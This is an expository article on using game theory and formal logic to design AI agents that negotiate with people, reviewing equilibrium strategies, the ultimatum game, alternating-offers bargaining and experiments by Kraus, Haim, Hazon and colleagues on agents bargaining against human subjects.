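# Game theory and logic in the design of AI agents that negotiate and cooperate with people

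## What game theory and logic offer an agent that deals with people

An automated agent is a computer program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals its owner has set. Some agents have to deal with people, whether to bargain over a contract, settle a meeting time, argue a case or divide up a task. Neither side controls the result, because what the agent gets depends on what the person does, and the person's choice depends partly on what they expect the agent to do. Game theory and formal logic both address this kind of situation. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other decision makers. Formal logic supplies exact languages for describing a situation and rules for deriving what follows from the description.

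In *Human-Agent Decision-making*, Sarit Kraus (2016), a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, asked whether designers can use game theory and logic to build agents that interact well with people. She had been building such agents for years and testing them on human subjects, and she had reason to doubt that designers could. Game theorists assume that every player acts as best they can to realize their preferences, but people make mistakes, and social and cultural habits influence their choices. Ten years later, the organizers of the HAN 2026 League, a contest for negotiating programs, still set much the same problem by requiring entrants to write a program that trades offers and free text with human subjects (*HAN 2026 Tutorial*).

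### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome, and it need not be money. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin. If the coins show the same face, the first player wins a penny from the second. Otherwise, the second wins a penny from the first.

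A strategy is a plan that gives an action for every situation in which the player might have to move. A strategy that includes chance, such as "show heads half the time, at random", is called mixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. When two cars meet on a narrow road, both keeping right is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both keeping left. The definition doesn't determine which one the drivers will choose.

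How much an agent can rely on its half of an equilibrium depends on the kind of game. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, a number *v* such that the first player has a strategy that yields at least *v* on average whatever the second does, and the second has one that yields at least −*v* on average whatever the first does. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) works this out for matching pennies, where *v* is 0 and the optimal strategy is an even mix of heads and tails. The even mix wins half the time and loses half the time whether the opponent shows heads or tails. A player who shows heads 70 percent of the time loses an average of 0.4 pennies a round to an opponent who notices and exploits the bias.

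*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) proves that in two-player zero-sum games, the strategies with the best worst case are exactly the equilibrium strategies, and all equilibria give the same value. It also gives an efficient algorithm for finding an equilibrium. An agent can therefore compute its half of an equilibrium without knowing anything about the other player, and it will earn at least that value on average, though not in every round, however the person plays. This is only a minimum, and an agent that adapts to the person can sometimes earn more. In matching pennies, for example, choosing heads or tails with equal probability earns nothing on average against someone who always shows heads, while a player who noticed the pattern would win every time.

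Most dealings between agents and people are general-sum games, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The guarantee does not hold in these games. In the stag hunt, the standard small example, two hunters choose separately between stag, which takes two to catch, and hare, which either can catch alone.

| Agent's payoff, partner's payoff | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
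|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes one player better off without making another worse off. The hare equilibrium is not Pareto efficient, because both players would be better off if they both hunted stag.

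Suppose the agent hunts stag, as the better equilibrium prescribes, and the partner hunts stag with probability 0.6. Stag then yields 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average, while hare yields 3. The agent has followed an equilibrium strategy and done worse on average than if it had ignored the partner and hunted hare. Stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it more than three times in four, and the agent can't tell from the payoff table whether this partner does.

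*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) shows that every Nash equilibrium gives each player at least their maximin value, which is the most that player can secure in the worst case. In the stag hunt, the maximin value is 3, and the equilibria give each player 3 or more. The theorem is less reassuring than it can look, because it covers only what players get when everyone plays the equilibrium. It doesn't limit how much a player can lose if their partner deviates. For example, both hunting stag is still an equilibrium even if a lone stag hunter gets minus 1,000 instead of 0.

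Tennenholtz (2011), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, drew the engineering conclusion. An agent should have a guarantee that does not rest on other players' rationality, and following an equilibrium can be dangerous when others fail to play their part. His alternative is the safety-level strategy, the one with the best worst case, and he took his motivating example from the game theorist Robert Aumann. The agent chooses a row and the other player a column:

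| Agent's payoff, other player's payoff | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose between their two options with equal probability, and the agent's expected payoff is 3. If the other player always picks the right-hand column instead, the agent's even mix brings an expected payoff of only 2. If the agent plays the top row three times in four, its expected payoff is ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 6 = 3 against the left column and ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 0 = 3 against the right. This strategy is not part of the equilibrium, but it secures the equilibrium's expected payoff whatever the other player does.

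Tennenholtz proved that this happens in a wide class of two-by-two games, those without ties or dominated actions, provided the safest strategy is a mixed one. The result can fail when the safest strategy is a single action. In the stag hunt, the safest strategy is always to hunt hare, which earns a quarter less than hunting stag with a reliable partner. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) argues that a maximin player in such games will probably be far too conservative, and proposes a compromise in which each side plays to hurt the other with some probability ε and otherwise responds as well as it can. Choosing ε still requires a judgment about the partner.

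### The ultimatum game

Players move simultaneously in the games so far, but in bargaining they move in turn. The simplest bargaining game is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of 10 units. If the responder accepts, they divide the units that way, and if not, both get nothing.

Backward induction solves such games from the end. The responder moves last, and 1 unit is better than none, so a responder who cares only about units accepts any positive offer. The proposer, foreseeing this, offers 1 and keeps 9. These strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that they remain a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach. (With whole units there is a second one, in which the proposer offers 0 and the responder, who loses nothing by it, says yes.)

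The extra condition rules out some Nash equilibria. Suppose the responder plans to refuse anything under 5 and the proposer offers 5. Neither gains by deviating alone, so this is also a Nash equilibrium. It fails the extra condition because a responder offered 3 would lose 3 by refusing.

People carry out the threat to refuse low offers. *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982) reported the first experiment, in which subjects divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 7 of the 21 proposers offered half and the average offer was 37 percent. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. When the subjects played again a week later, experience had moved proposers a little toward the equilibrium. The average offer fell to 32 percent, and only 2 of 21 offered an equal split.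 Responders also refused more offers than before, 5 of the 21.

Two decades of replications upheld the main finding. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. The average offer was 40.4 percent and the average rejection rate was 16.2 percent. Small stakes alone don't explain the size of the offers. The predicted offer fell by less than 6 percentage points between the smallest stakes in the data and the largest, which were more than a sixth of a country's yearly output per head. Higher stakes did make responders less willing to refuse.

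*Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis, reports that most responders refuse offers of 20 percent or less. If people accept an offer of 1 unit less than half the time, an agent that makes this equilibrium offer earns under 4.5 units on average. An even split that they accept nine times in ten earns it 4.5. Caution in Tennenholtz's sense doesn't help the agent choose an offer, because the responder can refuse any offer and the proposer's guaranteed payoff is always zero. The agent needs to estimate what this person will accept.

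Responders who refuse an offer may still be acting rationally. The calculation above treated units as payoffs, but a person who would rather lose 2 units than be treated unfairly has a different payoff from the one in the table, and refusing may maximize it. The experiments are usually interpreted along these lines, with proposers acting partly out of fairness and partly out of fear of refusal. An agent's designer may still be able to use backward induction once the payoffs are right, but seldom knows what they are.

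Game theorists handle such ignorance with types. A player's type is private information, usually about preferences, and the other player can only assign probabilities to it. Suppose a responder is either an easygoing type that accepts any positive offer or a type that refuses less than 4, and the agent gives the easygoing type probability *q*. An offer of 4 leaves the agent 6 for certain, and an offer of 1 leaves it 9*q* on average, so the low offer is better only if *q* exceeds two thirds. If there are several rounds and the person turns down 3, the agent can rule out the easygoing type, provided that people always act according to their type.

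### Descriptions that include the person

The logical approach starts from a different place. As Kraus describes it, the agent has a logical representation of its environment and its goals, and reasons from these to its actions. Take a scheduling assistant whose goal is a meeting with a colleague. Its description might contain the following:

1. The colleague is free at three o'clock.
2. If the assistant proposes a time when the colleague is free, the colleague accepts.
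3. If the colleague accepts a time, there is a meeting at that time.

These statements imply that proposing three o'clock achieves the goal, so the assistant proposes it. A designer can read the derivation line by line to see why the assistant made that proposal, which is harder with a table of learned numbers.

The derivation depends on the second statement, which is an assumption about the colleague. With that statement the derivation is valid, but the plan still fails if the colleague dislikes afternoon meetings. As in the stag hunt, an agent can reason correctly from a wrong premise about the other party. Logicians have richer languages, with operators for what a person knows or can bring about, and argumentation frameworks, which record which arguments attack which. These can describe the person in more detail, but somebody has to supply that detail.

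### Three uses of a formal model

Designers can use these models in three ways, and a model that is good for one can be bad for another. They can choose the agent's moves, as when a program computes an equilibrium and plays its own strategy from it. They can also predict what the person will do, and they can design the rules of the interaction or check rules that someone else has written.

Matching pennies shows that a good strategy against a person may be a poor prediction of what that person will do. Playing heads and tails with equal probability is safe against someone who favors heads, but it doesn't describe how that person plays. Tennenholtz accepted Nash equilibrium as a powerful descriptive tool but objected to using it as advice. Kraus goes further, arguing that people's observed behavior does not correspond to equilibrium strategies, and results from the ultimatum game support her.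 Researchers therefore often predict people's choices with a response model, a function that gives the probability of each choice a person might make in a given situation. Some response models keep much of game theory's structure but relax the assumption of perfect play. Quantal response adds noise, so that people choose better options more often but not always, and level-k reasoning limits how many steps people take when reasoning about one another.

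Well-designed rules can sometimes remove the need to predict what the other player will do. If the ultimatum game is replaced with the old method for sharing a cake, one player divides the 10 units into two piles and the other chooses which to take. Backward induction now gives an even split, since a chooser who wants units will take the larger pile. The divider doesn't even need to rely on that prediction, because making two piles of 5 guarantees 5 whatever the chooser does. An agent can rely on this guarantee even with a complete stranger, just as it can rely on the one in a zero-sum game.

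Checking rules can be partly automated with a model checker, a program that takes a formal description of a system and a requirement, and computes whether the system meets the requirement. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* covers versions for games that involve chance. If the description is right, a requirement that holds against every possible strategy of the other players also holds when those players are people, but one that holds only in equilibrium is guaranteed only if they play the equilibrium.

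### Why people are hard to model

A design that depends on what a person will do faces the difficulties Kraus lists. The agent does not know the person's preferences. People differ too much for a simple abstract model to cover them. Their choices are also noisy, so the same person may decide differently in two similar situations. These are separate problems. Better questions might reveal preferences, and more data might help sort people into groups, but because of the noise, even an agent that knew a person's preferences perfectly could predict their choices only as probabilities.

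Culture is a further complication. In the ultimatum game, the average offer was 26 percent in one experiment in Peru and 51 percent in one in Japan, though these had only 21 and 11 participants. Henrich (2004) links such variation to how people interact in everyday life, for which nationality is a rough proxy. One well-known comparison found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse. When Oosterbeek and colleagues grouped their results by region, offers did not differ significantly, but responders in Asia refused more often than those in the United States. They also pointed out that most cross-country studies had sampled a single city in each country, so a difference between Pittsburgh and Jerusalem might be no larger than one between Pittsburgh and New York.

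## Bargaining agents that follow the equilibrium strategy

The ultimatum game ends after one offer, but in most bargaining a person who rejects an offer can make a counteroffer, and both sides usually lose something by waiting. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what fully rational players would do under these conditions. Kraus and her colleagues later used the same kind of analysis to build an equilibrium agent, a program that follows its strategy in a computed equilibrium and assumes that the person follows theirs.

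### Rubinstein's alternating offers

Two players have a pie to divide. Player 1 proposes a division, and player 2 accepts or refuses. After a refusal, one period passes and player 2 proposes, and they keep alternating until one of them accepts. Each player values a share received next period at only a fraction of the same share received now. This fraction is the player's discount factor, *d1* for player 1 and *d2* for player 2. To a player with a discount factor of 0.9, the whole pie next period is worth the same as 90 percent of it now.

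Backward induction starts from a last period, and this game has none. But after two refusals player 1 faces exactly the same game as at the start, and that is enough to solve it. Let *x* be the share player 1 keeps when proposing, and *y* the share player 2 keeps when proposing. If player 2 refuses today, they can get *y* tomorrow, which is worth *d2* × *y* today. Player 1 therefore offers exactly that much and keeps the rest. The same reasoning holds when player 2 proposes, so:

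*x* = 1 − *d2* × *y*

*y* = 1 − *d1* × *x*

Putting the second equation into the first gives *x* = (1 − *d2*) / (1 − *d1* × *d2*). If both discount factors are 0.9, *x* is 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53, so player 1 asks for 53 percent of the pie and player 2 accepts at once. A less patient player gets a smaller share. If player 2's discount factor drops to 0.5, player 1 gets 91 percent. Crawford (2013) points out in *Behavioural Economics* that the advantage of going first disappears as both discount factors approach 1, and two equally patient players then split the pie evenly.

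The derivation assumes that player 1 gets the same share at every turn to propose. Rubinstein proved that there is no other subgame-perfect equilibrium. His proof is hard, but an easier one, which Rasmusen (2001) traces to John Sutton and Avner Shaked, applies the same reasoning to the largest and the smallest share that player 1 could get in any such equilibrium. Both equal *x*.

### Alternating offers between people

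The formula makes precise predictions, and experimenters soon tested them. Zwick and Mak, in *Gaming with Fairness*, describe a 1990 experiment in which pairs of subjects bargained over 60 Israeli shekels. The equilibrium gave the first proposer 91 percent when their discount factor was 0.9 and the other player's was 0.5, 60 percent when both were 0.67, and 18 percent when the first proposer's was 0.5 and the other player's was 0.9. In the average final offers, the first proposer's share followed the opposite order across the three conditions.

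A rule that the players get equal money fitted these results much better. It would also explain the reversed order, because when agreement comes late, it gives the larger share to the player whose money has shrunk more.

*An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining* (Ochs and Roth, 1989) found that the equilibrium had little predictive power if utility means money. First movers had an advantage whether or not the theory predicted one. More telling, players who refused an offer often made a counteroffer that would have left them with less money than they had just turned down. For example, a player might refuse 4 dollars out of 10, then ask for 60 percent of the pie after it shrinks to 6 dollars, which is only 3.60 dollars. A player who wanted only money would have taken the 4 dollars. Ochs and Roth found the same pattern when they reanalyzed earlier experiments, and they concluded that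 money did not measure what the bargainers wanted.

People sometimes do bargain as the theory predicts. In another 1990 experiment that Zwick and Mak review, delay cost each player a fixed sum instead of a fraction of the pie. The pie was 30 shekels, and in some games one player paid 0.1 shekels per period and the other 2.5. In equilibrium, the low-cost player takes nearly everything, and with experience, low-cost players generally got about that much.

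Zwick and Mak attribute the contrast to what the weaker player can achieve by holding out. When the pie shrinks, a player who keeps refusing offers reduces both shares toward zero and so makes them equal. With fixed costs, holding out only widens the gap. A 1994 experiment supports this explanation. Subjects bargained over $20, and each period cost one player $2 and the other 10 cents. In some games either player could quit, leaving both with nothing but their accumulated costs. In theory this option is worthless, since a rational player would never use it, and subjects used it in only 4 of 108 games. Yet by the third round of play, when the low-cost player moved first, that player got at least 80 percent of the pie in 59 percent of the games without the option and in none of the games with it.

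Bargainers outside the laboratory also depart from the predicted instant agreement. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, a study of more than 25 million eBay listings, reports that a third of the bargaining ended immediately. Most of the rest ended late or without a deal. Theorists can explain this by assuming that buyers and sellers don't know each other's preferences, but that can't explain the fishing dispute, where both sides knew all the scores.

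### The fishing dispute

Kraus's work on crisis bargaining began with a hypothetical hijacking. Kraus and Wilkenfeld (1993), in *A Strategic Negotiations Model with Applications to an International Crisis*, extended the alternating-offers model to negotiations that either side can abandon, and in which one side gains from delay while the other loses. Kraus, Hoz-Weiss and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving crises through automated bilateral negotiations*, built an agent that Kraus later called EQH. They tested it on people in a simulation of a real crisis from March 1995, when a Canadian vessel fired on and captured a Spanish trawler in international waters next to Canada's fishing zone.

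In the simulation, Canada and Spain exchange messages composed from menus. They bargain mainly over the season's total catch, which can range from 1 to 54 tons. Canada can also pay to retire up to 20 Spanish ships, Spain can cut its fleet's pollution, and each can impose trade sanctions. An agreement is worth 705 points to Canada, minus 5 for each ton, and 410 points to Spain, plus 10 for each ton, with adjustments for the other issues. Canada loses 5 points and Spain gains 10 for each period of delay.

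Either side can also walk out and use military force, with an uncertain result. At the opening odds, force by Canada has a 10 percent chance of success, a 30 percent chance of partial success and a 60 percent chance of failure. On average this is worth 425 points to Canada and 298 to Spain. If nobody has signed or walked out by the deadline, the status quo stays in place, worth 200 points to Canada and 325 to Spain before the adjustments for time and sanctions. There is always an agreement that both sides prefer to a walkout, so rational players would never use force.

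The agent computes its strategy backward from the last period before the deadline. For example, in a smaller game with invented numbers, two sides have ten periods to divide 10 points. A walkout is worth 3 points to each side on average, the status quo is worth 2, and each side loses 1 point for every period of delay. Both sides make an offer in every period, and one of the two is chosen at random to count.

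1. In period ten, a side that refuses can do no better than walk out, for 3 points. If the agent's offer counts, it offers 3 and keeps 7. If the other side's offer counts, the agent gets 3. On average it expects 5.
2. In period nine, each side can expect 5 points by waiting, less 1 for the delay. Neither will take less than 4, so the agent offers 4 and keeps 6.
3. In period eight, the agent expects 6 or 4 from the next period with equal probability. That is 5 again, less 1 for the delay, so it makes the same offer as in period nine. The same holds all the way back to period one.

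The agent therefore demands 6 points in each of the first nine periods and 7 in the tenth. A rational opponent never sees this repetition, because it accepts the first offer that counts.

In preliminary runs, people facing the equilibrium strategy became frustrated, and the talks often ended without agreement. Kraus blamed the agent's inflexibility, since the agreement it proposed did not change over time. The strategy also includes no replies to threats or comments, because in theory these have no effect.

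### The repairs and the results

Kraus and colleagues kept the equilibrium calculation and added rules of thumb, some of which the agent's owner sets before the talks begin. The owner decides how many points below its equilibrium value the agent will accept, and how much to inflate its first offer so that it has room to come down, as human negotiators usually do. The owner also chooses who opens (by default the agent, to get the talks going) and whether the agent proposes whole packages or one issue at a time.

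Other repairs add guesses about how people behave. In the simulation only the agreed catch is binding, so the original strategy did not rely on any other promise that a country would gain by breaking. The repaired agent assumes that people keep their promises and recomputes its offers accordingly. It can then ask Spain for a pollution cut that lowers Spain's score by 25 points and raises Canada's by 30. The agent also tries to predict walkouts. If the other side makes a threat or says the talks are heading somewhere dangerous, the agent raises its estimate of the chance that the other side will use force. If it expects a walkout and would do better by leaving first, it walks out.

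The main experiment consisted of 45 simulations with computer science students at Bar-Ilan University, who could earn up to five extra points on their final grade. The table gives average scores for the simulations that ended in agreement.

| Players | Simulations run | Canada's score | Spain's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 15 | 612 | 723 | 1,336 |
| Person as Canada, agent as Spain | 14 | 599 | 845 | 1,445 |
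| Agent as Canada, person as Spain | 16 | 607 | 827 | 1,434 |

As Spain, the agent scored significantly higher than people did in that role, even when Kraus and colleagues included the simulations that ended in a walkout (808 points against 669). As Canada, it scored slightly lower than people, averaging 607 points against 612 in simulations that ended in agreement and 554 against 595 overall, but neither difference was significant. Kraus later wrote in a survey that the agent scored higher in both roles, but these averages do not support that for Canada.

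The result for Spain also held at the University of Maryland. In 48 simulations there, with the countries renamed Thule and Ultima, the agent again played Spain's role and averaged 848 points when the two sides reached agreement. Its opponents, politics students with training in negotiation, averaged 568, significantly less than the Israeli students had scored against it.

The sum of the two scores rose significantly when the agent took part. Kraus attributes this to the agent's offers, which are always Pareto efficient, while people often accept agreements that are not. The ship subsidies support this explanation. Retiring 20 ships is worth 45 points to Canada and 100 to Spain, and every agreement with the agent included all 20, while pairs of people agreed on 13.5 on average. But about two fifths of the increase has another cause, the larger catch, which raises the sum because Spain gains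 twice as many points from each ton of fish as Canada loses. The average catch was 23.6 tons between people and more than 31 with the agent, whichever country it played. Spain gained in both cases and Canada did not, so the agent's success as Spain is partly due to terms that favored Spain anyway.

### Where the fault lay

The agent's failure in the preliminary runs could have come from the equilibrium concept, from the utilities its designers assumed, or from its lack of a model of the person. The calculation was sound, but an equilibrium strategy is a best reply only to an opponent who also plays the equilibrium. The fixed-cost experiments suggest that people can learn to play it when they cannot leave the negotiation. In the fishing dispute they could leave, and so could take revenge on the agent while losing less themselves. A student playing Canada who walked out at the opening odds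 lost about 175 points and the agent lost about 550, compared with the average deal when the repaired agent played Spain.

Revenge has no value in the score table, so the assumed utilities were probably wrong for some of the students. Experiments by the economist Alvin Roth and his collaborators, which Crawford reviews, suggest that correcting the utilities and running the backward induction again would not be enough. Pairs of subjects divided 100 lottery tickets, and each player's share set their chance of winning a personal prize, typically 5 dollars for one and 20 for the other. Since everyone should prefer a better chance of winning, the tickets measure utility whatever a person's attitude to risk. Between 8 and 33 percent of the pairs still failed to agree.

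Fairness mattered in these experiments too, since players with the small prize often asked for more than half the tickets when both prizes were known. But players with the large prize tended to hide it when they could, which people trying to be fair would be unlikely to do. Crawford sees bargaining as a coordination problem, in which each side has to guess what the other will hold out for and shared ideas of fairness help the guesses match. *Bargaining Outcomes as the Result of Coordinated Expectations* likewise treats mismatched expectations as an alternative to fairness in explaining why subgame perfection predicts poorly. An agent that repeats one offer does little to help the person adjust their expectations.

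The main fault of these agents is probably that they have no model of the person they bargain with. People's preferences over final deals, however well measured, can't explain why they resent an offer that never changes, because the deal is the same however the two sides reach it. Inflating the first offer changes how they reach a deal but can still lead to the equilibrium deal. In a later study that fits this explanation, *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences* (Hazon, Erlich and colleagues, 2024), the equilibrium agent did very well with people under rules that forbid repeating an offer.

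Even the repaired agent lost points because it knew so little about people. Students playing Spain had accepted an average of 23.6 tons from other students, but the agent, playing Canada, settled at 31.2. At 5 points a ton, the difference came to 38 points, some of which the agent could probably have kept if it had known what these students would accept.

Kraus and colleagues tested the repairs only together and gave no failure rate for the original agent, so it is unknown how much each repair contributed. The designers based the repairs on their own sense of how people negotiate. Kraus left open whether a formal method could produce an equally good agent without such manual adjustments.

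## Negotiation settings in which equilibrium agents did well

Unlike the fishing agent, which needed rules of thumb to negotiate with people, a later agent from Kraus's group followed its equilibrium strategy unaltered. It played the customer in a small market and scored far above people in the same role. Kraus found this very surprising because none of the many equilibrium agents she had tried before had outscored people this way.

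### The contract game

In *Human-Computer Negotiation in Three-Player Market Settings*, Haim, Gal and colleagues (2014) designed a game that resembles the market for phone plans. Two service providers compete for one customer, who moves a piece across a board of colored squares. The piece starts nine steps from each provider's goal square, and each step uses up a chip of the right color. The customer begins with 12 yellow chips, enough to reach the yellow provider, and 12 gray chips, enough to reach the gray one. Each provider begins with 40 chips in other colors. At the end, every chip is worth 5 points to its holder. If the customer reaches a goal, the customer and that provider each get another 150 points.

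The players negotiate before each move. In one round, both providers make offers without seeing each other's, and the customer can accept one. In the next round, the customer makes an offer to one provider. The game ends when the customer reaches a goal or stays put for two rounds in a row.

If a provider just gives the customer chips, the customer may still go to the other provider's goal. To prevent this, the yellow provider can ask for 11 of the customer's gray chips in return for some of its own. The customer then can't reach the gray goal, even with every chip the gray provider owns. Haim and colleagues call this a commitment offer.

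In equilibrium, competition leads each provider to offer the customer all 40 of its chips. A provider who loses the customer still has 40 chips, worth 200 points, while one who trades all 40 for 11 and wins the customer gets 55 + 150 = 205 points. A provider who offers fewer than 40 chips can therefore expect the other to outbid it. The customer accepts one offer, walks to that provider's goal and finishes with 370 points, compared with the 225 it could get by reaching a goal without a deal.

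The first experiments involved 398 students in Israel, the United States and China. *Human–computer negotiation in a three player market setting* (Haim, Gal and colleagues, 2017) extended them to about 500 students. Each game with an agent also had two human players. The table compares the agent's average score as customer with the scores of people who played the customer in all-human games.

| Country | Agent | People | People who reached a goal |
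|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 403 | 294 | 315 |
| United States | 383 | 279 | 288 |
| China | 365 | 231 | 294 |

Human customers started with enough chips to reach either goal, but 17 percent of them in Israel, 7 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China reached neither. Some gave away chips they needed. Others became so involved in negotiating that they stayed put for too long and the game ended. The agent always reached a goal, but that explains only part of its lead, since it also outscored the people who reached one.

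The agent also demanded more than human customers did. On average it asked for 23 more chips than it offered, while humans asked for about 7 more. A typical deal left the provider with 5 points of profit, similar to an offer of almost nothing in the ultimatum game. Even so, 12 of the agent's 15 games in Israel ended with a commitment, as did 10 of 15 in the United States and 7 of 16 in China. Games with this agent lasted about 10 rounds on average, compared with about 5 for all-human games, so providers may have given in reluctantly.

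The agent could have scored even higher. A few human customers earned more than 500 points by first collecting chips from one provider without making a commitment, then committing to the other. Haim and colleagues note that this is risky because the second provider may refuse after seeing the first lose out.

### Repairing the provider

As a provider, the equilibrium agent offered all 40 of its chips for 11. If the customer then fails to reach the goal, the provider is left with 55 points instead of 200. If the customer succeeds with probability *p*, the trade is worth 55 + 150*p* points on average, which is more than 200 only when *p* is above 0.967. Human customers reached the goal less often than that in all three countries.

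In the 2014 results, people significantly outscored the agent as provider in China (220 points against 179) and in the United States, but not in Israel. The 2017 article is inconsistent. Its results section reports no significant difference in any country, but its discussion still describes people as ahead. The agent's lead as provider is not close to its lead as customer in either version.

Haim and colleagues then built SP-RAP, which keeps the equilibrium calculation but changes two of its assumptions. First, it replaces the assumption that the customer will reach the goal with the success rate from all-human games in the same country: 0.93 in the United States, 0.83 in Israel and 0.60 in China. Second, it is risk-averse. It values a score *s* at 1 − *e*^(−α*s*), where α is a positive constant, so each extra point adds less value than the one before, and the agent prefers a certain 200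 points to a gamble that averages 200.

For the same 11 chips, SP-RAP first offered 33 chips in the United States, 26 in Israel and 19 in China. Given the success rate, a provider in China that cared only about its average score would break even at 29 chips, so the lower offer of 19 presumably comes from risk aversion.

Customers accepted SP-RAP's smaller offers about as readily as the original provider agent's, with 71 percent of SP-RAP's games ending in a commitment, compared with 74 percent of the original agent's. SP-RAP averaged 240 points in Israel, where human providers averaged 200, and 255 in China, where they averaged 220. Kraus wrote that it outperformed people in all three countries, but the 2017 article reports a significant lead only in Israel and China. American customers made the fewest mistakes, so the repair had the least to correct.

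Even SP-RAP offered customers more than it needed to. In the all-human games, customers had accepted every offer that gained them at least 50 points. Haim and colleagues therefore programmed a version that offered a gain of just 50 points, which in Israel meant opening with 21 chips instead of 26. In 16 further games in Israel, people accepted this version's commitments as often as SP-RAP's, and the average score rose to 265. The change was based on data from fewer than 50 offers.

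All the students received 12 dollars regardless of their score, so they may have taken less care to reach the goal, or minded a bad deal less, than people paid by score. Haim and colleagues cite earlier work on the same game platform in which paying by score made no substantial difference.

### Alternating offers and vetoes

The other success came in two-person bargaining, where equilibrium agents had usually failed. Hazon and colleagues studied a protocol that the economist Nejat Anbarci introduced in 1993. Two sides choose from a finite list of outcomes, which each ranks from best to worst. They take turns offering an outcome, and refusing an offer vetoes it permanently because neither side may offer that outcome again. If they refuse all the others, the last remaining outcome stands.

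Here is the article's six-outcome example, with letters for the outcomes and an agent that moves first:

| Rank | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | F |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | C | E |
| 4 | D | A |
| 5 | E | C |
| 6 | F | B |

Before the last outcome is reached, the person receives three offers and the agent receives two. The person can therefore veto their three worst outcomes, A, C and B, and the agent can veto its two worst, E and F. This leaves D, which is the equilibrium result.

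Under the equilibrium strategy, the player making an offer proposes a remaining outcome that both sides could still veto, if there is one. Otherwise, the player proposes the remaining outcome the other side likes least. The player receiving an offer works out which outcome would be left if both sides followed this rule and refused every offer, and accepts only an offer at least as good as that outcome.

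In the example no outcome is on both veto lists, so the agent opens with B, the person's last choice, and the person refuses. The person offers F, the agent's last choice, and the agent refuses. They go on to refuse C, E and A in the same way, which leaves D. The person turns down A, their fourth choice, because they can see that refusing it will leave D, their second. The agent could have reached the same outcome sooner by opening with D, since the person would have done best to accept at once.

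Each side can protect itself without knowing the other's ranking. If the agent offers A, B and C in its three turns and refuses only E and F, it gets D or something better whatever the person does. In general, a player who offers and accepts only outcomes outside its current veto list always avoids roughly the worst half of its ranking. The equilibrium strategy is different, and sometimes involves offering an outcome that both sides dislike.

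### Choosing a city

Hazon and colleagues tested the protocol on 150 computer science students, who each had to agree with a partner on one of seven cities for a company retreat. The researchers assigned each player a ranking of the cities and showed both players both rankings. Each student played ten games with different pairs of rankings, from identical to exactly opposite. One hundred students negotiated with each other and 50 with an agent that followed the equilibrium strategy, and none knew whether their partner was a person. After the researchers removed games with implausibly fast or slow replies, 462 games between people and 478 with the agent remained.

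Games between people ended in the equilibrium city 56 percent of the time, and games with the agent did so 67 percent of the time. Choosing at random would give about 14 percent. But people rarely got there by following the equilibrium strategy. In games between people, more than 60 percent of replies matched the strategy in every case, but fewer than 20 percent of offers did. People settled after an average of 2.2 offers, while two equilibrium players would have needed seven.

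Casella (2006) had found something similar in a laboratory test of a voting mechanism, whose efficiency closely matched the theory although the voters' choices did not. In the city game, two people could produce the same effect by reading down their rankings together and stopping at the first city that has appeared on both lists. Hazon and colleagues proved that the equilibrium outcome is always a city that this method can select. Sometimes two cities qualify at the same depth, as A and D do in the example, and only one of them is the equilibrium outcome.

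In the three of ten cases that had such a tie, pairs of people chose the equilibrium city 46 times and the other qualifying city 56 times. They were probably looking for a fair compromise, which usually happened to be the equilibrium.

In seven of the ten cases, the agent obtained cities significantly higher in its ranking than people in the same role did, by 0.3 to 1.1 places on average. In the other three, there was no significant difference.

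One case shows how the agent gained from people's mistakes and what it risked. The person's first choice was Buenos Aires and their third was London, while the agent put London first and Buenos Aires second. The equilibrium result was Buenos Aires, and 30 of 46 human pairs chose it. The agent opened with Tokyo, which neither side wanted. After refusing Tokyo, about a quarter of the people immediately offered Buenos Aires. The agent turned it down, which removed it from the list, and could then steer the talks to London. These people should have offered another city that both sides disliked and saved Buenos Aires for later.

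In this case, 29 of the 47 games ended in London, too many to result from that one mistake alone. Another six ended in Tokyo, the agent's sixth choice, because the person accepted the opening offer. The cautious strategy would have prevented this, but Hazon and colleagues did not test it with people. They planned to repeat the study with participants from other backgrounds and cultures, but no such study seems to have appeared.

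### Why equilibrium play worked here

Haim and colleagues suggest that people accepted the customer agent's lopsided deals because the providers were competing. Other experiments provide good evidence for this. *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991) compared two-person bargaining with markets of several people. In all four countries, the markets converged to equilibrium but the bargaining did not. According to *Gift Exchange and Reciprocity* (1998), competitive laboratory markets usually reach equilibrium within a few periods, even when one side takes all the income. But Haim and colleagues ran no version with a single provider, so nobody knows how much competition mattered in the contract game. Competition was also not enough to make the provider agent succeed in the same market.

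Kraus adds that the customer agent could ask again after a refusal. In another game she studied, the equilibrium agent had only one chance to make its selfish final offer, and people usually rejected it. The long contract games are consistent with the idea that asking again helps, but the two games differ in many other ways. Repetition can also do harm, as it did in the fishing dispute.

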